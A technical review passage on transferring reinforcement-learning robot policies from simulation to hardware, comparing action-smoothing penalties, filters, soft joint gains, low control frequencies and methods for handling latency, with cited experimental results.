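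Evidence that rapid switching breaks parts is weaker. *ROBEL* (2019), which describes low-cost robots for learning experiments, reports that 19 of the 150 motors bought at one site broke over 9,000 hours of training, and 10 of 40 at another over 5,000 hours. These counts include the development period, and the vibration it mentions came from repeated collisions, not from switching commands. *SLIM* (2025), about a Unitree Go1 quadruped with an arm on its back, mentions damage to the arm's gears and pauses to let the leg motors cool, but doesn't link either to rapid switching. Other researchers only warn of harm. Chisari's team writes that jerky inputs could damage actuators, and Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, cite a review of oscillating bearings but measured no wear themselves.

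### Penalising change through the reward

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the change between successive commands:

reward − w · ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

Here a_t is the list of joint commands at step t, w is a weight, and the squared term adds up the squared changes over all joints. Another version penalises the second difference, which measures how much the change itself changes:

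‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖²

If a command rises by 0.2 per step, its squared first difference is 0.04 and its squared second difference is zero. A command that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 each step has the same squared first difference, but its squared second difference is 0.16. Penalising the second difference therefore discourages shaking while leaving more room for a fast, steady leg swing.

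A reward penalty reaches the policy only indirectly. When the reward is low, the algorithm has to work out whether the robot was in a bad situation or the commands were too abrupt, as Chisari and colleagues point out. Their race car shows how much this can matter. The policy chose how fast to change the throttle and steering, 100 times a second, so penalising large actions meant penalising fast changes. (Limits on those rates also ruled out instant reversals. Steering from one extreme to the other took at least 0.2 seconds.)

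With the penalty in the reward, the car learned slowly and lapped the simulated track in 11.3 seconds, compared with 10.0 seconds without a penalty. The team then moved the penalty into the loss, which the algorithm minimises when it adjusts the network. This let the algorithm calculate directly how each network weight affects the penalty, without trial and error, and the simulated lap time fell to 9.8 seconds. On the real track, this policy averaged 11.43 seconds and the unpenalised one averaged 13.53. The team left the reward version out of the real-track results because it did so badly.

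Reward penalties can work well with the right weight. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded motions with penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The largest weight gave smooth walking but prevented the humanoid from learning a backflip. With a weight of 0.1, it learned a smooth backflip, though more slowly. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that sparse rewards make tuning harder because a penalty can stop exploration, and that some earlier studies found more oscillation with a penalty.

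### Filtering the commands

A low-pass filter between the policy and the PD controller needs no change to the reward. The simplest kind follows

T · du/dt = a − u

where a is the policy's command, u is the filtered command and T is a time constant. Its cut-off frequency is 1/(2πT). The filter delays slow commands by about T, so stronger smoothing means more latency:

| Cut-off | Delay of slow commands | Share of a 25 Hz oscillation that passes |
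|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 32 ms | 20% |
| 10 Hz | 16 ms | 37% |
| 20 Hz | 8 ms | 62% |

Minitaur's policy loop had a latency of 15 to 19 ms. The 5 Hz filter would roughly triple that delay and still let through a fifth of the ripple.

The policy also has to account for the filter. Mysore and colleagues added several filters to an already trained policy on a simple simulated task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place could also fail completely, because the filter's output depends on past commands and a policy that receives only the current state lacks this information. Adding a history to the observations helped on simple tasks but not on the drone.

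Filters are still an option. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) lists a low-pass filter among the existing remedies and cites a controller for a bipedal robot. But Xie and colleagues warn that filtering greatly weakens the robot's response to pushes and can hurt dynamic motions.

### CAPS and the drone

Mysore's team instead changed the policy's loss. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

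J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

J is the algorithm's usual objective, and π(s) is the policy's command in state s. The temporal term, with weight λ_T, penalises differences between the commands for consecutive states. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, does the same for the current state and s̄, a copy of it with added random noise about as large as the expected sensor error. The spatial term makes the policy less sensitive to noise and to small differences between the simulator and the robot.

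The first test of CAPS was a task with no noise or complicated dynamics, in which a number had to match a target. The ideal command equals the error. Ordinary algorithms learned something close to a two-level switch and oscillated around the target, while CAPS came close to the ideal linear response. The task had no motor to simulate wrongly, so reinforcement learning can produce needless switching even without an inaccurate actuator model.

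The experiments on the real drone used ten policies for each version of the penalty, each trained with a different random seed. The smoothness score in the table is an average of the signal's frequency components, weighted by frequency, so a lower score means a smoother signal.

| Controller | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
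| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, consistent with the reported power saving of almost 80%. Its tracking error was 79% higher, though still acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS policies could fly, but only a handful of Neuroflight's could.

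The reduction in current may not all come from the two penalties. Neuroflight's elaborate reward was already designed to encourage smoothness, and Mysore's team replaced it with a much simpler one. The table omits policies trained with the simple reward but without the penalties, because the team didn't consider them safe to fly. The team also says that CAPS reduced motor heating and wear, but gives figures only for current.

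They also noticed that networks were more prone to jerky control when issuing commands much faster than the machine could respond. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports less oscillation on real robots at lower policy frequencies.

### Lipschitz-constrained policies

The spatial term in CAPS approximates a mathematical property called Lipschitz continuity. A policy has it if, for some constant K and any two states,

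‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

With K = 2, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the command by at most 0.02. A perfect bang-bang switch has no finite K, because the tiniest change in the state can flip its output from −1 to +1. With K = 10, the same flip requires the state to change by at least 0.2, so the switch becomes a steep ramp. The policy can still use full force, but a tiny error can't reverse it.

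Lipschitz-constrained policies, which Chen and colleagues introduced for humanoid walking, encourage this with a gradient penalty. *DAMP* (2026), another humanoid walking method, adds it to the loss in this form:

average of ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing command a in state s, and the gradient measures how quickly its logarithm changes with the state. For a Gaussian policy with mean command μ and a fixed spread σ, the gradient works out as

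Jᵀ(a − μ)/σ²

where J is now the policy's Jacobian, a table of how much each command changes per unit change in each state variable. The difference a − μ is the random exploration added to the command. Each sample therefore tests the policy's sensitivity in only one random direction, but the average over many samples is ‖J‖²/σ², which covers the whole Jacobian. Although the name speaks of a constraint, this is a penalty, and it doesn't guarantee any particular K.

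A network's structure can provide a firmer limit. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. After this division, no matrix can amplify the difference between two inputs.

Xie and colleagues penalise the whole Jacobian directly. This made each training iteration about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network, so they also designed a network that outputs a feedback matrix, which multiplies the robot's state to give the command. This matrix is the Jacobian, so the penalty takes almost no extra computation. The table gives the percentage of the command signal's energy above 10 Hz.

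| Training | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Change penalty in reward, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Change penalty in reward, weight 1 | 1.5 | Did not learn | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz gradient penalty | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, matrix network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

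The Jacobian penalty's main advantage over the reward penalty is that it worked on all three motions with the same weight. On the backflip, however, a reward penalty with a weight of 0.1 gave smoother results, possibly because the body's state changes so fast that even a policy with low sensitivity has to change its commands quickly.

The Lipschitz penalty performed poorly, but the test was probably unfair. Xie's team gave it the same weight as the Jacobian penalty, but their formula omits the division by σ². With their exploration variance of 0.01, the penalty as written averages about a hundredth of the full Jacobian penalty.

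He and Nakamura got better results by penalising the Jacobian only when it exceeded a chosen limit. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, a limit of K = 2 reduced their energy measure from 7.58 to 5.09. They label this measure in joules, but it is the average of torque times speed, which is power. Commands became smoother, though joint velocities became slightly jerkier. The baseline was easy to beat because they had removed its penalty on command jitter and cut several other smoothing penalties to a tenth.

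### Choosing where to smooth

Smoothing the policy equally in every direction can suppress reactions the robot needs. Several methods from 2026 therefore use the states the robot actually visits to decide which commands should be similar.

Kwak and Hwang train a second output of the network to predict the policy's current command from the previous state. A penalty pulls the real command towards this prediction, so unpredictable noise affects the command less. They combine this with a second-difference penalty. Across six simulated benchmarks, their smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell by an average of 43.3% with the PPO algorithm and 27.9% with SAC. A simulated Franka arm's average error in reaching its targets also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a simulated ANYmal, the smoothness score fell by 18% and the reward by 4%. They report no hardware tests.

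Ahn, Kwak, Hwang and colleagues later dropped the spatial part. They used only a temporal penalty like the one in CAPS and raised its weight steadily from zero during training, so that the policy learned the task before it had to become smooth. They also proved that this penalty has a spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their commands towards the next command, and so towards each other. The average squared difference between the two commands can't exceed twice the average temporal penalty.

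On the simulated four-legged Ant with PPO, this lowered the smoothness score from 1.464 to 0.127 and more than doubled the reward. Kwak and Hwang's earlier method scored 1.111 for smoothness. The team also reduced oscillation on a physical robot. In the drone results, however, the temporal term alone left the commands much rougher than full CAPS did. The gradual increase may explain part of the difference, because it allows a stronger final penalty.

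Sometimes a sound idea fails because of how researchers implement it. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, revised L2C2, a method from 2022 that compares the policy at the current state with its behaviour at random nearby points. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how far the state moves in one step. They found three faults:

- The penalty was meant to be stronger for closer points, but it measured distance by the largest deviation in any variable. With 50 variables, that is almost always close to the maximum, so nearly every point received a weak penalty.
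- Its measure of the difference between two policies levelled off when they differed a lot, which left almost no gradient where smoothing was most necessary.
- It averaged over all the data, so many smooth points could hide a few very abrupt ones.

The new version corrects the distance, uses a measure with no upper limit and gives the worst points more weight. Kobayashi and Yamanaka added it to Unitree's training code for the Go2 quadruped, which already had smoothing terms in its reward. In ten trials on the real robot, the resulting policy followed speed commands about as well as the standard policy, with lower joint speeds and torques and less mechanical work.

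### Spectra from a humanoid

*Athena-WBC* (2026) has the clearest measurements of what each kind of penalty removes. In it, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated 80 kg XPENG humanoid to follow recorded human motions. Their baseline used the training recipe of SONIC, an earlier motion-tracking system whose reward penalises effort and abrupt commands. They removed those penalties, then tried two smoothing losses in their place, CAPS and its variant Grad-CAPS, which penalises second differences.

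For each version, they calculated what share of the variation in the commands between 0.5 and 25 Hz was above 8 Hz. In the table, action rate is the average squared change from one command to the next, and success rate is for a difficult set of motions not used in training.

| Smoothing | High-frequency share | Action rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties (SONIC baseline) | 0.009 | 0.54 | 91.8% |
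| None | 0.063 | 1.46 | 95.3% |
| CAPS loss | 0.011 | 0.85 | 93.3% |
| Grad-CAPS loss | 0.007 | 0.56 | 93.4% |

Without smoothing, the high-frequency share was seven times the baseline's, and it rose in nearly all of the 4,319 motion clips. But the success rate also rose, so the reward penalties had been preventing motions that the robot was capable of. Grad-CAPS removed the jitter and kept a little under half of the gain in success rate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties on abrupt commands, because the team also removed penalties on torque and on joint speed and acceleration.

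After further training, the final policy succeeded on 94.9% of the difficult motions, but its action rate was 1.03, almost twice the baseline's. Some motions also had a slow sway that stronger smoothing losses did not remove, because it changes the command very little from one step to the next. The team has not yet published measurements from the real robot.

### Does smoothing only treat the symptom?

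None of these penalties corrects the simulated actuator, and ANYmal still fell with two of its three policies despite a penalty on abrupt changes. When Xie and colleagues transferred their smooth policies to Boston Dynamics' Spot, they also added an actuator model based on the manufacturer's specification.

Smoothing does remove part of the error. Suppose the real actuator is a simple lag with a bandwidth of 10 Hz. It passes only 37% of a 25 Hz command but 98% of a 2 Hz command, so a simulator that ignores the lag still gets the size of a smooth policy's torque nearly right. The 2 Hz command still arrives about 16 ms late. Smoothing therefore reduces the error from limited bandwidth much more than the error from latency, and it does nothing about the torque a motor loses at high speed.

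Limiting the policy's sensitivity can also help with latency, by lowering the gain of the feedback loop. He and Nakamura give a formula for the combined stiffness of the policy and the PD controller. For a single joint it is

stiffness = Kp · (1 − α · J)

where J is the change in the policy's output per radian of joint movement and α converts that output to a target angle. They use α = 0.25. With J between −2 and 2, the stiffness stays between 50% and 150% of the PD controller's own. Softer joints can tolerate more delay, as the earlier joint example showed.

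Tightening the constraint helps only up to a point, because it also restricts the policy's response to velocity, which may provide useful damping. He and Nakamura found that reducing K much below 2 made the robot unstable.

Whether smoothing impairs fast reactions depends on the method and the task. The drone tracked less accurately, a heavy reward penalty prevented the backflip, and increasing the weight of the revised L2C2 term slowed the simulated Ant, but the race car became faster. In a harder test on the Go2, Kobayashi and Yamanaka doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands. The standard policy fell, while the smoother one stayed upright. They show this in a video but give no success rate, so the evidence is modest.

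The main argument for smoothing is that it needs no torque sensor, motor data or recordings from the robot, and that a loss penalty can be a small addition to existing training code. Even with a good actuator model, smoothing remains useful for limiting heat and gear wear.

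## From 2020: transfer with soft gains and slower policies

Engineers can change the PD controller's gains and the policy frequency without knowing anything about the motor. By choosing suitable values, several teams have transferred policies to real robots without an actuator model.

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained Unitree's four-legged Laikago robot to trot and pace. Their policy added corrections to a rough, repeating pattern of leg movements about 40 times a second, and a plain PD controller turned the resulting targets into torque. The controller used a stiffness of 40 N·m per radian and a damping gain of 0.5. An earlier team had tried the same gaits on this robot with a stiffness of 220, and that team's policies needed further adaptation on the hardware.

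The policies worked on the real robot straight away, although the team had not randomized the physics during training. When trotting, the real robot handled a 10 kg payload, compared with an average of 9 kg in simulation, and 16 ms of latency, compared with 17 ms. Pacing transferred less well, with the real robot carrying 8 kg, compared with 20 kg in simulation. The robot only had to keep its balance for ten seconds in these tests, so they show little about how well it followed commands.

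The team then trained trotting policies with a stiffness of 160 rather than 220, which could make the robot unstable. For one version, they also randomized mass, inertia, stiffness and latency.

| Trotting policy | Sideways push withstood in simulation | Latency tolerated in simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness 40 | 50 N | 17 ms | Worked |
| Stiffness 160 | 18 N | 17 ms | Failed |
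| Stiffness 160, randomized | 12 N | 41 ms | Failed |

Latency probably did not cause the failures. The real robot's latency was usually below 4 ms, and the randomized policies could tolerate ten times that. In the earlier joint calculation, the same increase in stiffness cut the delay margin by two thirds, but the stiff Laikago policies failed differently. Their movements were rigid and depended on exact contact timing. If a foot had not landed by the time the policy required contact, the leg sometimes kicked backwards.

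### How a soft joint passes on torque

Suppose a policy needs 20 N·m from a joint at rest. With a stiffness of 40, it sets the target 0.5 radians away, and with a stiffness of 160, 0.125 radians away. If the joint then moves 0.1 radians towards the target before the next command, the torque falls to 16 N·m in the soft joint and to 4 N·m in the stiff one, ignoring damping. The soft joint therefore delivers roughly the intended torque even when the leg isn't quite where the policy expected. The stiff joint reaches the intended position more accurately, but it uses much more torque to correct the same position error.

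Xie and colleagues describe the soft policy as behaving like a torque controller and the stiff one like a position controller. Recordings from a hip joint fit this description, since the joint stayed far from its targets under the soft policy and followed them closely under the stiff one. Xie and colleagues took the idea from a comment by Hwangbo and colleagues, whose ANYmal policy learned to account for position errors and use them to produce force. Hwangbo's team had chosen its stiffness of 50 by dividing the usual torque range (±30 N·m) by the usual range of motion (±0.6 radians).

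A policy could command torque directly instead, but Hwangbo and colleagues point out that an untrained position policy makes the robot stand, while an untrained torque policy mostly makes it fall. The PD loop also keeps correcting the torque between commands. Without that loop, a policy in *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) that set torques 200 times a second to make a robot's foot follow a path caused too much vibration to use on the hardware. The policy transferred after the researchers used the network's Jacobian to adjust the torque 40,000 times a second between the policy's decisions. They had not yet tried this on walking.

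The Laikago comparison doesn't completely isolate stiffness. Xie's team gives no damping gain for the stiff policies, and if it stayed at 0.5, the joints were also less well damped. Even with a soft stiffness of 40, pacing policies that received no measurement of the body's velocity often fell sideways, and neither randomization nor training with sideways pushes fixed this.

Randomization did help with latency. Policies trained without it failed when latency exceeded 17 ms, but a policy trained with random latencies of 0 to 20 ms could handle 32 ms in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing every parameter was less useful and lowered the trot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the parameters that tests show to matter.

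### Slower policies on ANYmal C

The Laikago policies trained at about 40 Hz but ran at 250 Hz on the robot, with a light filter on their targets. The team worried that the larger jumps between infrequent targets could damage the motors.

*Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion* (Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis, 2022) also used low control frequencies on the robot. The work was inspired by animals, which move nimbly despite slow nerves and muscles. In a 40 kg animal, about 67 ms pass between sensing something and reaching full muscle force.

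"Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion" compared policies trained at 5, 8, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 Hz for ANYmal C, a later ANYmal that still has springs in its joints. The joint stiffness was 80 and the damping gain was 2. The main policies trained with an actuator network but without dynamics randomization. On the robot, the 200 Hz policy made the joints vibrate even though it had trained with the actuator network. The vibration weakened at lower frequencies and was gone at 25 Hz. The 8 Hz policy walked at about 1.5 m/s, while the 5 Hz policy was stable only at low speeds.

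The team also transferred policies trained without the actuator network, and these walked stably but less smoothly. The paper doesn't give the frequencies of these policies. In the Tech Briefs video *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust, Dynamic Robotic Locomotion*, the team says the network is unnecessary below 25 Hz.

Slower policies also tolerated more latency in simulation. The last column converts the limit into policy steps.

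| Policy frequency | Longest latency before failure | Policy steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 90 ms | 0.45 |
| 10 Hz | 90 ms | 0.9 |
| 25 Hz | 65 ms | 1.6 |
| 50 Hz | 50 ms | 2.5 |
| 100 Hz | 30 ms | 3 |
| 200 Hz | 20 ms | 4 |

Part of the reason is probably that holding each command acts as a delay, even with ideal simulated actuators. A 10 Hz policy therefore has to learn movements that still work when its information is 100 ms old.

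Gangapurwala and colleagues attribute the results to the time a joint takes to settle. At 5 Hz, the joint has nearly reached each target before the next arrives. It ends up in much the same place even if the simulated actuator is somewhat inaccurate, so the policy can work as a planner and leave the details to the PD loop. At 200 Hz, the joint is still moving when the next target arrives, and its state depends on exactly how the actuator responds. The policy then has to learn those dynamics, including any errors in the simulator.

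This explanation fits the lowest frequencies best. With a damping gain of 2 and the inertia of 0.1 kg·m² used in earlier examples, a joint's swing shrinks to 14% in 200 ms, the interval between commands at 5 Hz. At 25 Hz the interval is only 40 ms, which leaves 67% of the swing, yet the real robot had already stopped vibrating when the policy was slowed to that rate. Slowing the policy may also help in a simpler way, because a 25 Hz policy can't alternate its commands faster than 12.5 Hz.

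The claim that fast policies need information about the actuators has better support. In one simulated test, the policies also received a map of the terrain and had to cross stairs. The 200 Hz policy succeeded 52% of the time and the 10 Hz policy 86%. When the team added recent joint positions and velocities to the inputs, the success rates rose to 88% and 92%. With randomization as well, they were 95% and 94%, so the fast policy no longer did worse on stairs.

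The comparison also favoured slow policies because the team kept the number of decisions per training iteration constant, which gave a 10 Hz policy 20 times as much simulated walking per iteration as a 200 Hz policy. This may account for some of the slow policies' robustness, and for their faster learning when measured in iterations.

A slow policy still needs a fast, well-damped PD loop. With no damping gain, a real ANYmal C joint could keep oscillating around its target. The team's supplementary *Analysis* reports that a simulated robot with a 10 Hz policy could walk with its PD loop running at only 13 Hz, but that with the loop below 25 Hz, the joints oscillated too much for the team to consider that setup for the real robot.

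### Differences from the 2019 ANYmal

The ANYmal C results may seem to contradict the 2019 failure with ideal actuators, but several settings had changed.

| Policy | Frequency | Stiffness / damping gain | Actuator network in training | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, ideal actuators | 200 Hz | 50 / 0.1 | No | Fell |
| 2019, main policy | 200 Hz | 50 / 0.1 | Yes | Walked |
| ANYmal C, fast | 200 Hz | 80 / 2 | Yes | Vibrated |
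| ANYmal C, slow | Below 25 Hz | 80 / 2 | No | Walked, less smoothly |

The clearest changes from the 2019 policy that fell are a much lower policy frequency and a damping gain 20 times as high. On ANYmal C, the PD loop could therefore do more of the braking that the 2019 policy had to time itself. Low stiffness can't explain the difference in outcome, because the 2019 policy had the softer joints.

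The two fast policies that trained with an actuator network also behaved differently. Hwangbo's policy received recent joint history, which the team considered essential, and trained with sensor noise and varied bodies. The ANYmal C policy that vibrated had neither joint history nor randomization. An accurate actuator model alone therefore didn't prevent the vibration, though it isn't clear which omission mattered most.

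Running the 2019 policy with ideal actuators at a lower frequency, and changing nothing else, would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment. The evidence so far supports the combination of slow commands and damped joints, but not either one alone.

### Better model fit, worse transfer

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal varied the gains more systematically, testing 49 combinations of stiffness and damping on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. For each combination, they moved the real arm along a slow sine wave and adjusted the simulated joints' stiffness, damping, inertia and friction to match. They then trained policies to reach a set of joint angles or a hand position, and compared 30 runs on the real arm with the same runs in simulation.

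Stiff, overdamped joints (damped so strongly that they approach the target slowly, without overshooting) gave the best model fit, with an error more than ten times lower than with other gains, but they transferred worst. On a measure that combines squared position and velocity errors, the average difference between real and simulated runs was 0.043 with these gains and 0.010 with the others when the task was to reach joint angles, and 0.198 and 0.123 when it was to reach hand positions. The main problem was rapid oscillation, which also occurred when the team randomized the simulator's parameters by up to 10%.

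A model of a stiff joint can fit better yet transfer worse because the stiffness hides the model's errors. For example, 1 N·m of friction missing from the simulator shifts a joint by 0.025 radians at a stiffness of 40, but by only 0.0025 radians at 400. The model of the stiff joint looks ten times more accurate on a test that measures position, although its friction is just as wrong. Strong damping similarly hides flexibility in the joint and other fast effects.

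The policy then adds feedback that the fitting test didn't include. If a slightly unexpected reading makes the policy move the target by 0.01 radians, the torque changes by 0.4 N·m at a stiffness of 40 and by 4 N·m at 400. The larger change can push the arm further from the states the policy encountered in simulation, which produces an even less familiar reading and another correction. Bronars, Park and Agrawal propose this as the cause of the oscillations, and two of their observations support it. The stiff joints were stable when the commands were smooth, and during the oscillations the policy received readings that had hardly ever occurred in simulation.

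The actuator may also have contributed. The team's control software limits changes in torque to 990 N·m per second, but the team allowed some violations in simulation. At that rate, a change of 20 N·m takes about 20 ms, a full policy step at 50 Hz. Stiff gains turn small changes in target into large changes in torque, so they are more likely to reach the limit and add lag that the policy did not train with. The team didn't test this.

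Lower policy frequencies reduced jitter here too. Across all gain settings, 21.8% of runs ended in jitter at 100 Hz and 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the largest drop between 50 and 20 Hz. The team trained new policies for each frequency. They explain the result much as Gangapurwala and colleagues do, saying that the joints have more time to settle between commands.

These transfer tests involved only an arm reaching through free space, so mistimed contacts can't explain the oscillation, though they may on Laikago. The tests also don't show which gains are best for a robot that has to balance. *ECO* (2026) reports that high ankle gains made a walking humanoid unstable when its feet touched the ground. The researchers blamed sensor noise, and lowering the ankle gains made the robot more robust on uneven terrain.

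These problems are hard to predict from simulation scores. Bronars, Park and Agrawal found successful policies for both stiff and soft gains in all seven of their simulated tasks, including walking with the G1 humanoid, after tuning the training settings for each.

### Agility and the robot's hardware

With a policy running at 8 Hz, ANYmal C moving at 1.5 m/s can travel about 19 cm before the policy responds to a slip or a push. On rough ground in simulation, the 8 Hz policy did worse than the 10 Hz one because it reacted too slowly. The team found 25 Hz the best compromise between robustness and quick reactions.

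How much a slower policy reduces agility depends on the movement. Hwangbo's team trained a 20 Hz policy to get ANYmal up from a fall and found no difference in performance at 100 Hz, because the joints moved fairly slowly. They expected walking and running to need much higher frequencies. Yet the 8 Hz policy, though on a newer robot, matched the 1.5 m/s that their policy for fast running had reached at 200 Hz. *EvoControl*, which describes a method for training a slow policy and a fast one together, warns that a slow policy over a PD controller can limit what the combined system is able to do.

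A robot with soft joints can still resist pushes firmly. In a simulated test by Bronars, Park and Agrawal, one policy held its position about five times more firmly than another, although its joints were 32 times less stiff. It did this by moving its targets to resist each push. This resistance relies on the policy's slower feedback loop, so on a real robot it would be more sensitive to latency than stiffness from the PD controller.

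Xie and colleagues expect a larger reality gap in running and jumping than in their trot and pace. For a running jump, Guan, Yu and colleagues (*Impedance Matching*, 2024) compared how simulated and real joints responded at different frequencies and adjusted the simulator to match, rather than relying on gains alone. Their quadruped jumped 38 cm high, about 85% of the height that a leading trajectory-planning method achieved.

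A robot's actuators may matter more than either setting. Solo12, a light quadruped, walked on the first attempt even though its simulation included neither an actuator model nor a bandwidth limit. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes this to simple randomization and probably to the robot's light, fast actuators.

By contrast, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that heavy robots, such as large humanoids, need stiff joints to hold their limbs up against gravity. Doubling every dimension of a robot increases its mass eightfold and doubles its limb length, so the required stiffness grows 16-fold. Motor torque grows only eightfold. The same random change in a joint's target therefore uses twice as much of the available torque, and early in training the motors are often at their limits. Lower gains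 make learning easier but transfer poorly on such robots.

Smaller random changes would reduce this problem, and the tuning in *Tune to Learn* included the size of the policy's commands. But its only humanoid was the G1, which is smaller than Apollo, the humanoid Morgenstein's team used.

Morgenstein and colleagues instead trained a first policy for Apollo with soft gains and deliberately idealized actuators, without latency, friction or limits on torque and speed. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first one's movements in an accurate simulator with the real robot's stiff gains. The second policy ran on Apollo without further training, but the team doesn't report a success rate or compare the method with training directly in the accurate simulator.

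## From 2020: adding delay to training

Soft gains and slow policies help a robot cope with a delay that was absent from training. With latency injection, the simulator delays observations or commands during training so that the policy learns to act on old information. Tan and colleagues did this for Minitaur in 2018. However, delay also breaks an assumption behind most reinforcement learning algorithms, and adding delay to the simulator doesn't fix that.

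### The missing commands

The assumption is the Markov property, which holds if the current state and the next command are enough to predict what happens next.

Suppose a policy has to stop a joint. Each command changes the joint's velocity by up to 1 rad/s, and readings arrive two steps late. The latest reading is +2 rad/s. If the policy sent 0 in both of the last two steps, the joint is still moving at +2 rad/s and needs braking. If it sent −1 both times, the joint has already stopped, and more braking would push it backwards. A policy that receives only the reading can't distinguish these two cases.

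Latency also affects learning on real robots. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes training directly on Minitaur, reports that latency and incomplete observations made the system non-Markovian and significantly degraded learning.

The missing information is the two commands already sent, so the remedy is to add them to the policy's input:

x_t = (s_{t−2}, a_{t−2}, a_{t−1})

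Here s is the observed state and a is a command. In the example, the current velocity is the reading plus the two commands, which gives 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 in the first case and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed that a decision problem with constant or random delays can be reduced to one without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. Ordinary learning algorithms can then solve this enlarged problem, which researchers call the augmented problem.

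The same input works if the readings are immediate but the commands take two steps to act. The policy then needs the velocity at the moment its new command takes effect, which is the current velocity plus the two pending commands. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that observation and action delays are equivalent in this sense and can be added together.

Augmentation doesn't remove the delay, however. If someone pushed the joint during the last two steps, the policy couldn't detect it from the old reading and the commands. Liotet also proves that a longer delay lowers the best score any policy can achieve.

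### How the input grows

A policy that runs at a lower rate needs a shorter history to cover the same delay. On a robot with 12 joints, each step of delay adds 12 numbers to the input, so a delay of 40 ms adds 24 numbers at 50 Hz (two steps) and 96 at 200 Hz (eight steps).

A network can easily take 96 more inputs, but the exponential growth in possible histories as the delay increases is harder to handle. Even with only two possible commands per joint, there are 4,096 combinations for one step and almost 17 million for two.

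*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) measured the effect of delay on simulated benchmarks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the SAC algorithm averaged 8,608 points without delay. With delay and the augmented input, it averaged 2,131 points at 5 steps, 946 at 10 and 111 at 20. These are averages over a million training steps, so they partly reflect slow learning. The delays are also long by robot standards, since each HalfCheetah step lasts 50 ms.

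Their own method relies on many histories leading to the same state. In the joint example, sending −1 and then 0 leaves the same velocity as sending 0 and then −1, so a policy can treat the two alike. The practical version waits for the late observations and matches each one with the command that acted on that state. It trains an ordinary policy on this delay-free record and aligns the delayed policy with the ordinary one. This raised the HalfCheetah scores to 5,226, 4,551 and 4,089. The theory behind this version assumes a fixed delay and no randomness in the robot's motion, although moderate noise in the commands did little harm in simulation.

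### When the delay varies

Over a wireless link, the delay can change from one message to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues recorded WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot, with outliers of up to a second. Their augmented state contains the latest observation, the current observation and action delays, and the last K commands, where K is the longest total delay in steps. The two delay values help determine how old the observation is and which commands have already taken effect.

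In the simplest test, with a constant delay of one step, SAC performed almost randomly when it received only the delayed observation, but it learned the task with the augmented input. Many real robots walk with a similar delay and no special algorithm, possibly because their policies usually receive the previous command or a short history anyway.

Even with the right input, SAC has trouble matching rewards to the commands that earned them. It also learns from stored experience, in which the lists of recent commands come from older versions of the policy. Ramstedt and colleagues' algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), rewrites those lists. If the total delay is five steps, a new command cannot affect the observations and rewards that arrive before those five steps have passed. DCAC can therefore replace the old policy's commands with the current policy's without invalidating the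 recorded observations and rewards. This gives it several consecutive steps that the current policy could have produced, so it can add up their actual rewards instead of relying on an estimate after one step.

DCAC clearly outperformed SAC with the same augmented input, both with a constant total delay of five steps and with the recorded WiFi delays. None of the algorithms handled the WiFi delays on the four-legged Ant.

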